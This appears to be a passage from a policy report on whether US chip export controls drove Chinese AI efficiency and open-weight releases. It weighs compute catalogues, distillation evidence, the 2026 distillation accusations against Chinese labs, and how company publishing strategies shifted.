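The timing of two events also complicates the results. The calculation compares each week with the one just before the event, and the first chip controls came out on the last day of China's week-long National Day holiday. Chinese developers probably forked less that week, so some rise afterwards was likely anyway. Jin and colleagues also compared language-model projects with other software, which should remove much of a holiday effect but not the effect of news about language models. For example, DeepSeek released V3 in the last week of December 2024, inside the window for the fourth event.

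ChatGPT, the most obvious alternative cause, came out on 30 November 2022, nearly three weeks after the October window closed. It therefore cannot explain the rise within that window, although it probably explains much of the longer growth in papers and model releases. The choice of events is harder to defend, because the CHIPS Act mainly subsidises factories in the United States and its window overlaps with that of the first export controls. Some days in September 2022 therefore count as "after" one event and "before" the other. Repeating the calculation for randomly chosen dates would show how often a gap of this size appears without a change in US policy.

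Even a firm result would concern the use of open software, since a Chinese developer who forks Meta's Llama counts the same as one who forks Qwen. It would provide little evidence about why Alibaba or DeepSeek publish their weights. Jin and colleagues also trace the Chinese government's support for open and collaborative innovation to 2015, seven years before the chip controls, so that support did not begin as a response to the controls.

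### Chinese models in papers and patents

The same team's findings on where Chinese models have spread do not depend on the timing of the controls. The team searched paper titles and abstracts for five families of open models, including Qwen and DeepSeek. Chinese and American researchers mentioned the Chinese families at broadly similar rates. Company researchers, from 35 American and 11 Chinese corporate groups, slightly preferred models from their own country. Mentions are a loose measure of adoption, because a paper that tests Qwen for bias counts as much as one that builds on it.

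In American patents and patent applications, by contrast, Llama, ChatGPT and Claude appear often and the Chinese models hardly at all. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and compliance departments keep the Chinese names out, so that patents understate how much American companies use these models. Delay may be another reason, because the patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing. An application that built on R1 and was filed in the month of the model's release would usually not have been published until July 2026.

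They also examined 1,981 American and Chinese models on a public leaderboard, most of them versions modified by outside developers. In every size class, the best modified versions repeatedly equalled or beat the official releases, with the largest advantage among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The best of 1,792 modified versions would score well partly by chance, and some developers surely trained for the test. Still, any estimate of how far published weights can spread a capability has to account for later modifications by others as well as the model's performance at release.

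### How much compute an invention takes

RAND's Lin and Heim argued that chip scarcity hampers innovation because a developer with few chips can try fewer ideas. The size of this effect depends on how much compute each experiment needs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 inventions used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. All concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each invention, Barnett added up the operations in the experiments from the paper that introduced it and, where possible, recorded how powerful the hardware was.

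Many of the inventions took little computation. The inventors of the transformer trained each model in their paper on a single machine with eight GPUs from 2016, using about 4 × 10^19 operations in total. Barnett estimates that researchers limited to eight H100s could still have developed about half of the 36 inventions. Nine needed hardly any computation, mostly because they rearrange a calculation without changing the answer, so nobody has to train a model to check that it still works. Some of those nine still required a big cluster for a short time. The inventors of one method for splitting a model between GPUs tested it on hardware as powerful as nearly 500 H100s.

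Barnett concludes from this that chip controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably have enough hardware already. The conclusion is more convincing because it is inconvenient for Barnett, who wants governments to limit training compute.

The finding about eight H100s does not cover DeepSeek's own work. The catalogue gives a hardware figure for only 23 of the 36 inventions, and none of DeepSeek's five is among them. It does give their operation counts, and three of the five are among the five entries that used the most operations. The experiments for multi-head latent attention took 1.56 × 10^23 operations, about 3,900 times as many as those for the transformer. At the speed V3's chips reached in training, eight of them would have needed about 19 months to run these experiments, while the 2,048 that trained V3 could have finished in a little over two days.

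The published experiments for all five DeepSeek inventions add up to about 15 per cent of the operations in V3's main training run. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek used for its own cost estimate, they would cost less than $800,000. A company with eight GPUs could not have done this work in a reasonable time, but it was no great burden for DeepSeek, even with its limited supply of chips.

Failed experiments may have used a lot of compute. Barnett counts only experiments that researchers reported, and calls the totals a lower bound on the compute they used. If DeepSeek used ten times as much as it reported, its five inventions took about one and a half times as much compute as V3's main training run. Lin and Heim's argument is about these failures, so Barnett's catalogue does not refute it. The catalogue also omits later tests at larger scale, everything that closed companies keep secret,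 and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1.

Developing new methods also takes increasing amounts of compute. Excluding methods that needed very little, the number of operations used to develop a new method has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power of the hardware about 2.1-fold. If that continues, a typical new method in 2028 will require the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks a limit at that level might begin to slow progress.

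The catalogue's dates are only weak evidence for the scarcity theory. One of the 21 inventions from before October 2022 was Chinese, compared with five of the 15 that came later. But all five are DeepSeek's, and they are in the catalogue because DeepSeek used them in V3. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work, which inflates the Chinese share. The other 12 of the 17 catalogued inventions used in V3 came from outside the company.

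The catalogue also cannot show how scarcity affects researchers' choices, because it covers a period when the leading laboratories had plenty of compute. Barnett expects that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments, give up on bad ideas sooner and look for inventions that take less compute to develop. If so, scarcity would change which methods people invent. Most past inventions took little compute to develop, which means only that a shortage need not prevent such inventions and is not required for them.

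### The size of the compute gap

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) starts from a roughly tenfold gap in compute between the leading American companies and their Chinese and open-weight competitors. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guess that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many.

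A tenfold gap is the low end of Junyang Lin's range for the two countries and half the figure Liang Wenfeng once mentioned. MiniMax and Z.ai are small companies, so comparing Anthropic with Alibaba would presumably give a smaller ratio. Spending is also an imperfect measure of computing power, because a dollar buys fewer operations when the best chips are unavailable or have to be smuggled in.

National totals are harder to establish. The database of large AI computers used in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the computing performance that the market research company IDC estimates for China. A ratio between Chinese and American computing performance based on known machines could therefore be far too high or too low, depending on how complete the American records are.

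On Epoch AI's combined index of test scores, China's lag behind the United States has stayed about the same, while the gap in training compute has grown somewhat. Epoch AI is wary of concluding from this that Chinese developers have been getting more capability out of each operation relative to American developers. The compute figures cover single training runs instead of whole budgets, and some of the largest runs produced models that were inefficient for their size. Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that the overall compute gap has hardly changed, and that this is why the capability gap has not changed either.

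### Inventing, copying and distilling

A method helps a company catch up only if it helps that company more than it helps rivals. If both the company and its rivals become three times as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. Epoch AI applies this test to three things a company short of compute might do.

Scarce compute might help a developer invent better methods, though for a different reason from Hicks's argument about prices. A developer whose training runs are small loses less when a risky idea fails, so it can take more risks, while one with an enormous run at stake may keep to methods that work. However, experiments use most of the compute that AI companies buy, and some methods save more compute at larger scale. Rich companies can also pay for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's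 lower cost of living. The transformer, the scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI concludes that companies with more compute are, if anything, more likely to invent better methods.

A lab with less compute might copy other labs' methods instead. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with little public information and perhaps half the compute. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1's release. But a copier still has to find out how a method works, then wait for its own training run to finish. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Labs with more compute copy from labs with less, too, which limits how far copying can narrow the gap.

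Distillation is different because only the company that is behind has a stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek demonstrated distillation clearly when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
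|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest model kept 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH. On GPQA, where guessing among the four answers gives 25 per cent, it had learned very little. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. Distillation can therefore save a company a great deal of compute if it wants a narrow skill, but less if it wants a broadly capable model.

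The evidence on distillation is thinner for broad ability. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its developers' method. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only 56 per cent of the time, though the smaller model does worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI guesses from such cases that distillation lets a company get several times as much from its compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. A developer still has to do its own reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well in many settings, and the leading companies can withhold their best models.

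### Accusations of distillation

Whether Chinese companies have distilled American models, and on what scale, became a public dispute in 2026. That February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic told American senators Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges since April. The figures had grown again by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) blamed seven Chinese laboratories.

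The last column of the table is a rough conversion that assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | 13 million | 130 billion |
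| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 1.5 trillion |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 230 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 121 billion |

DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into the Qwen models, so every total except the first would be more than enough to make a difference. Some of this traffic was not training data, however. Anthropic writes that Alibaba also used Claude for help with its own research and infrastructure. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. If that is true, people who tested these models through the companies' own services may partly have been testing Claude. Testers can avoid this problem by running the published weights themselves.

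Anthropic argues that much of the rapid progress of Chinese companies depends on American models, so people are wrong to take it as proof that innovation can get around the chip controls. It adds that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. This second argument is weak for small jobs, because training a 32-billion-parameter model once on 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, which eight H100s could finish in about three days. It is stronger for a company that wants to add reinforcement learning or train a much larger model.

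Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long campaigned for the chip controls, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. But it names companies, gives volumes and dates, and in Alibaba's case identifies the models, Qwen 3.5 to 3.7, that it says the outputs helped to train. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, American government agencies also accused six companies on 8 September, but neither they nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI overall. At the end of that month OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and blamed part of it on people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the connection.

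The accused companies have said little in detail. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered questions from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times by the day after the June accusation, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless in September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the ministry's argument that developers everywhere distil, including American ones. This is true of distillation in general, but it doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

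In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked that this would be a Guinness record, saying that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Anthropic had first launched Fable on 9 June, and foreign users regained access on 1 July. Five weeks is still very short for training a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch. It could be long enough to add distilled data at the end, since the last stage of training DeepSeek's V3 took only 0.2 per cent of its chip-hours. Moonshot could also have learned from earlier Claude models.

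Moonshot AI's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its new architecture. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised the release for other reasons, agreed that distillation could not account for K3's performance. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers complained about the lack of evidence. OpenAI's own accusation also does little to explain K3, because *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to the first week of July, about two weeks before Moonshot announced the model.

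### Scarcity and distillation as rival explanations

If a company with a tenth of a rival's compute matches that rival after six months, the field's general progress explains only part of the tenfold difference, leaving a factor of about three to six. Epoch AI attributes a gain close to that size to distillation. A Chinese company that distilled successfully could therefore have kept up without being more inventive than its American rivals or learning anything from chip scarcity.

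The case for distillation is stronger for some models than for others. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. More than a year later, Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, fewer than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into Qwen. OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025, but o1 did not show users its full reasoning, which would have made it a poor teacher. Epoch AI mentions attempts to identify a model's teachers from the words it overuses. These could suggest that DeepSeek switched from learning from OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight they deserve. The case is much stronger for the 2026 Qwen models, because Anthropic alleges both a huge volume of exchanges and their direct use in training. But Alibaba, which develops Qwen, is one of the Chinese companies with the most compute, so the company accused of the heaviest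 distillation was not the one that needed it most.

In 2023, the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Epoch AI guesses that the company's Doubao Pro was inefficient for the compute that went into it. But ByteDance also had enough compute for one of the largest training runs in China, so its case does not show whether Chinese efficiency comes from distillation or from chip scarcity.

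## Who published weights, who did not, and when they changed course

The chip controls have applied to every Chinese AI company since October 2022, but only some publish the weights of their best models, and several have switched between publishing and keeping them closed. This record only partly fits the idea that a shortage of chips is the main reason for publishing. If it were, the companies with the fewest chips should publish the most, and companies outside China, which can buy whatever chips they can afford, should have little reason to publish at all.

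### Why a company might give a model away

A company has already paid for training by the time it decides whether to publish a model, so publishing puts future revenue at risk. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) put the cost of training a frontier open-weight model at around $200 million. Most American companies recover such sums by charging for access. The paper argues that Chinese companies train more cheaply and can draw on cheap capital from state-controlled banks. That may explain how they can afford to publish their models, but even a company with low costs would prefer to charge for access.

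Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, the company's director of product strategy, has said that DeepSeek's R1 changed the management's mind by showing that a developer could become famous by publishing its weights and still earn money from its API, the paid connection through which other companies' software uses a model. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, quote Li on why a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market: "people just don't accept your API". A customer that runs the weights on its own servers doesn't have to send its data to a Chinese company.

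Alibaba can also earn money when people download its models, because some rent its cloud computers to run them. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models create demand for inference. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares this with Huawei's telecoms business and sees the free weights as a way to sell related products and services. A cloud company needs plenty of chips to profit this way, so this motive should be strongest where the chip shortage is mildest.

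Free models also limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, which leaves them less money for research. This is a better motive for a country than for a company. If Moonshot gives away a model and Anthropic has to cut its prices, Moonshot bears the whole cost and all of Anthropic's competitors benefit.

Weak demand at home means Chinese companies give up little revenue by publishing their models. They had registered 820 language models with the government by early 2026, according to Kotasthane and colleagues, and a price war had pushed prices towards zero. Apart from the motive that concerns chips directly, the other reasons usually given for publishing are recruiting, which Liang Wenfeng has stressed, and encouragement from the state.

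### The case that companies publish because they cannot serve everyone

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it had run out of computing capacity. It still planned to publish the weights within days. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at Brookings, expected cloud platforms such as Databricks to offer the model once the weights were out. Moonshot could then reach users through chips that other companies had bought.

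The argument's basic economics are sound. Suppose a company has enough chips to serve one million customers, but three million want its model. If other hosts serve the remaining two million, the company loses no sales it could have made, and it gains influence and possibly future customers. If it had enough chips for all three million, it would lose sales to every competing host.

Chips for training are also easier to find than chips for inference on this scale, because training needs a fixed number while inference needs more as users are added. Kotasthane and colleagues, who do not accept Chan's explanation, estimate that serving a mass-market AI can take ten to a hundred times as many computers as training it. *How to understand China's LLMs as a business*, from the Chinese technology newsletter AI Proem, describes inference capacity as the limit on what Chinese companies can earn from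 their APIs.

But a company with too few chips has options besides publishing its weights. It can raise its price until demand falls to what it can serve, as DeepSeek first did with V4. It can also license the model to a few foreign cloud companies for a fee and keep the weights from everyone else. If it publishes the weights, it gives up that fee and lets other hosts undercut its own price. A shortage explains why a company would want outside hosts, but not why it would give them the model for free. Li's point about trust, or the hope of fame, seems necessary to explain that.

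The timing of K3's release also fits the theory poorly. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote about the planned open release on 17 July, before Moonshot closed its subscriptions. Moonshot may have expected the shortage, but being overwhelmed by sign-ups was not what led it to publish. It had also published K2's weights a year earlier.

Chan argues that chip limits make publishing weights more attractive, but he does not claim that they fully explain it. His Brookings explainer *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026), published a few days after the release, focuses on low prices and users' freedom to adapt the models and does not mention the inference shortage.

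### The Takshashila rebuttal

Kotasthane and colleagues call the inference-shortage explanation a myth and raise two objections to it. The weaker one is that China has more inference capacity than it needs. They cite reports of idle capacity at Chinese cloud companies and add that older chips such as the A100 and H800 handle inference well. BIS has barred sales of both chips to China since at least 2023, so Chinese companies cannot legally buy more of them. They also mention pressure on Chinese cloud companies to raise prices, which would be unexpected in a glut. Their paper came out on 7 August 2026, less than three weeks after Moonshot turned subscribers away. Some Chinese data centres may well stand idle because they have the wrong chips or are in the wrong place, while the companies with popular models run short.

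DeepSeek suspended new registrations in January 2025, when R1 became the most downloaded free app in the United States. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute the suspension to poor planning for a sudden surge in demand rather than to a lack of hardware. But the two causes are hard to separate, since a company with easy access to chips could have rented more.

The critics' better objection is that companies with plenty of chips have published their models while companies short of chips have kept theirs closed, the opposite of what we would expect if scarcity led to open weights. Alibaba has China's largest cloud business and publishes more models than anyone, while start-ups with few chips often tried to charge for closed models first. Meta published its Llama models although no export control limited its chips.

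Z.ai and Moonshot kept their flagship models closed in 2024, when both were short of chips and the export controls had been in force for more than a year. This is evidence against the theory that chip scarcity led Chinese companies to publish weights. Alibaba fits the theory much better. It has repeatedly kept its largest models for paying customers, as the theory would predict for a company with plenty of chips. Many of its open models are small, and Digital Today attributes Qwen's popularity with developers largely to these.

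### Companies under the same controls

The table shows which of their main language models the companies have published.

| Company | Under the chip controls | Published weights | Kept closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes | V3, R1 | None of its main models |
| Moonshot | Yes | Kimi K2, K3, K3.1 Pro | Kimi in 2024 |
| Z.ai | Yes | GLM-4.5 and several later models | 2024 flagship, GLM-5-Turbo |
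| Alibaba | Yes | Most Qwen models; promised for Qwen3.8 | Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.7, Qwen4-Max |
| ByteDance | Yes | Some smaller or specialised models | Doubao |
| Tencent | Yes | Some models | Hunyuan flagships |
| Baidu | Yes | Older Ernie models | Ernie 5.0 |
| Meta | No | Llama | Muse Spark |
| OpenAI | No | gpt-oss | GPT flagships |
| Google | No | Gemma | Gemini flagships |

The Chinese companies with the most chips are generally the most closed. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu all sell cloud computing or run enormous consumer apps, and all four have withheld the weights of flagship models. The start-ups, which have fewer chips, publish more weights. This pattern supports the scarcity theory, but the Takshashila paper misses it by concentrating on Alibaba.

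But the start-ups also differ from the big companies in ways unrelated to chips. ByteDance can offer Doubao to hundreds of millions of people who already use its apps. Tencent and Baidu have business customers and sales staff. Moonshot had none of these advantages, so it had more to gain from the publicity of a free release and less revenue to lose. Comparing these seven companies therefore cannot separate the effect of having few chips from the effect of being small and unknown.

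A shortage of inference capacity may also lead a company to keep its models to itself, as ByteDance's case suggests. AI Proem reported an off-the-record explanation that ByteDance had not opened its API because its inference resources were already strained. Anonymous hearsay is weak evidence, but the response makes sense, because a company with a popular app can reserve its scarce chips for its own users and doesn't need other companies to host its models.

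Companies outside China publish weights without facing a chip shortage, so a shortage is not necessary for publishing. Meta began publishing its Llama models in 2023, although it kept its 2026 model, Muse Spark, closed. Mistral of France has also published models. According to Scientific American, the American start-up Thinking Machines published its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. OpenAI and Google publish some weights but reserve their most capable models for their own services. The main difference between China and the United States in 2026 is therefore how capable a model companies are willing to publish. A chip shortage might account for some of that difference.

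### The wave after R1

DeepSeek and Alibaba had been publishing model weights since 2023. Most other Chinese companies followed only after DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax changed their strategies within months. They released Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax M2. Companies better known for their apps or products, including Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan, then began to train and publish their own models.

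Moonshot's change was the most striking. In March 2024 its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that closed models would always end up better because they attract more talent and money. He thought publishing a leading model would probably be irrational: "It's the laggards who might do that instead". By August 2025, after K2's release, he described open release as a mixture of belief and strategy. He said it did not improve the base model but could bring in customers, such as a start-up that trained a specialised legal assistant on top of K2.

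The chip controls preceded this wave by more than two years. The most visible change in the meantime was that DeepSeek had become world-famous by giving a model away, which Li says persuaded Z.ai. Competition then made it harder for others to stay closed, because few customers will pay for a closed model when an equally good one is free. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) suggests that chip scarcity probably encouraged many of the innovations that Chinese companies have published. That claim is about efficiency and does not explain why the companies published them.

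### The turn to closed models in spring 2026

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* (April 2026) reported that Alibaba had launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as services on its own cloud, and that Z.ai was keeping GLM-5-Turbo closed. Alibaba later did the same with Qwen3.7. ChinaTalk argued that the companies were closing models because they needed money. Gulf investors had put about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI, but only about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese government had praised open source in policy documents but had hardly paid for it.

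Z.ai had also gone public that January, so it had shareholders to satisfy. According to Digital Today, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, told investors that customers who had planned to run open models on their own servers were moving to cloud APIs, and that the company no longer needed open source to become known abroad. Li had said almost the opposite the previous November. If both were right, Z.ai had gained what it needed from open source and could start charging.

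Z.ai closed one of its models when customers became willing to pay. Under the inference-shortage theory, the company should have become more willing to let others host its models, because serving more API customers takes more chips.

Staff at Alibaba and Moonshot reportedly disagreed about the change, mainly over revenue rather than chips. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute at Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to publish everything and management cared more about API revenue. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in the Australian think tank magazine The Strategist, reports a similar split at Moonshot. Moonshot technicians told the author in May that researchers liked open models for what they could build with them, while the marketing team wanted the income from closed ones.

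ChinaTalk's headline overstated the shift away from open weights. DeepSeek and Moonshot had not closed their main models, and Z.ai published the weights of another large model in June. According to The Strategist, only Alibaba had stepped back from publishing its flagship models.

### The return in July, and Alibaba's second retreat

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. The week of the announcement, President Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time and endorsed "open source and openness" there. On 19 July Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8, its next flagship, and ten days later Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that the release was expected soon.

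According to The Strategist, Xi's speech was probably why Alibaba changed course. Alibaba also had another reason, because a smaller competitor had just promised to give away one of the best models in the world. Three days is too short to tell the two influences apart, and too short for a change in Alibaba's chip supply to be a likely explanation.

Xi's wording left the companies a good deal of freedom. The slogan he used dates from 2017, according to The Strategist, and officials have applied it to data sets, cloud computing and chip designs as well as models. The chair's statement from a government meeting at the conference called for an open-source ecosystem but also for respect for companies' choices about intellectual property.

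Alibaba and Moonshot operate under the same government and the same chip controls, but they made opposite decisions about their flagship models within weeks of each other. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reported on 27 November that Moonshot had published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and described it as the largest open model in the world.

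### What the Chinese government wants

China's 2021 five-year plan, issued before the chip controls, encouraged institutions to publish their code because officials thought this would speed up technical progress. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes openness as part of an industrial strategy. In this account, wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which lead to wider use, while robots and factories that run on AI produce data for better models. Luong also argues that openness helps Chinese companies stay close to the frontier with limited compute.

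Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, give the chip shortage a larger role. They argue that China supports open weights because it cannot match American hardware and so benefits when developers around the world improve its models at their own expense. Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their software to a model directly. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can run a published model offline, without relying on a supplier who might cut them off. These advantages are real, but the Chinese founders whom Cheung and Wang quote describe the size of the compute gap without saying that officials chose openness because of it.

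State money has little influence on whether companies publish their weights. Kotasthane and colleagues report that provincial governments give companies vouchers for 20 to 50 per cent of the cloud computing costs of training, which companies save whether or not they publish the model.

Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's Ministry of Commerce had held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times carried the report as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), which linked the discussions partly to worries about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos. According to Quartz, the talks covered both open-weight and closed models and had no timetable.

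On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export China would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data. It could restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading abilities, as Chan Ho-him (2026) reported in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

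However, the draft does not ban open release. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would not cover technology that is already public or foreign use of Chinese models through apps and APIs. New open releases would get a simplified licence, which *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes as automatic. Even an automatic licence would give officials a procedure they could tighten later. The American framework of January 2025 exempted open weights altogether.

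Companies had to start registering some technology transfers on the day the ministries published the draft. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within a week, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster and quoted in AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). According to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), MiniMax's registration covers open releases and foreign licences for some of its recent and forthcoming models. Public consultation ended on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro suggests that the draft had not stopped companies from publishing models with far more than 2 trillion parameters.

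Kotasthane and colleagues predicted in August that China would begin to restrict its best open models in late 2028, once a few large companies dominated the market and foreign customers depended on their cloud services. The draft came ten weeks after that prediction, though nobody yet knows how strictly officials would apply it.

Some Chinese scholars want firmer limits on dangerous models. Huang Li, whose research has support from a national fund, proposes that the government forbid the publication of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree to something similar. A senior engineer at Z.ai was less worried, telling Cheung and Wang in an interview that few people have the compute to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which does,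 already has better models. This reasoning applies better to states than to a small group, which would need only one copy of a model.

### How much of this chip scarcity can explain

R1's fame, the price of API access and competition between companies explain the timing of these changes better than anything known about chips. Export controls applied throughout, so their existence alone cannot explain why Z.ai was closed in 2024, open in 2025 and partly closed by spring 2026. The severity of the shortage did vary. The United States agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, a few months before the turn to closed models, and that timing could support the scarcity theory. But Zhang Peng attributed Z.ai's change to its customers, and ChinaTalk attributed the wider turn to a lack of money.

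Chip scarcity explains somewhat better why start-ups publish more than big companies, and why Chinese companies publish better models than American ones do. It probably made Moonshot's decision on K3 easier. But neither comparison can separate the effect of scarcity from the effects of being small, little known or distrusted abroad.

The controls may matter more indirectly. If Yang was right in 2024 that only companies that are behind publish their weights, anything that keeps Chinese companies behind gives them a reason to publish. That would also fit Meta and Mistral, which had plenty of chips but weaker models than OpenAI. It would also mean that Chinese companies might stop publishing as they catch up, whether or not they get more chips. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed after reporting that it had beaten one of Anthropic's models on coding tests. But Moonshot, which Yang still leads, has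 so far done the opposite of what he predicted. It published K3 when the model ranked third in the world on one independent index.

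## What happened when chip supply changed

American policy on chip sales to China has changed direction several times since 2023, and each change is a rough test of the idea that scarcity drives progress. If Brookings was right that the controls may be speeding up China's AI progress, a tighter supply should not slow Chinese developers. If scarcity only makes them work harder on efficiency, their models should come out later but need less compute for the same capability.

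Such tests are hard to interpret. Export rules limit new purchases but let companies keep the chips they already own, so any effect may take a year or more to reach a finished model. Officials also tend to tighten the rules when Chinese progress alarms them. The United States restricted the H20 less than three months after DeepSeek released R1. In August 2026, weeks after Kimi K3 came out, the Trump administration was preparing a new rule on renting chips abroad, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. A strong Chinese model and a new restriction will therefore often appear close together even if the restriction did nothing to produce the model.

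### Where the chips came from

Chinese companies have had more chips than the rules alone would suggest. A researcher on Bloomberg Technology estimated that AI computing capacity inside China comes in roughly equal parts from Chinese-made, legally imported and smuggled chips, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). If that is right, smuggling has raised the total by about half. The estimate is uncertain, especially for smuggled chips, which nobody declares.

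Malaysia's exports of servers to China rose by several billion dollars after the United States barred direct chip sales, and the servers were so expensive that they almost certainly contained AI chips. Smuggling seems to have peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025. The later fall could mean that enforcement improved or that smugglers got better at hiding their shipments. But restricted chips have become more expensive inside China, which suggests that supply did tighten.

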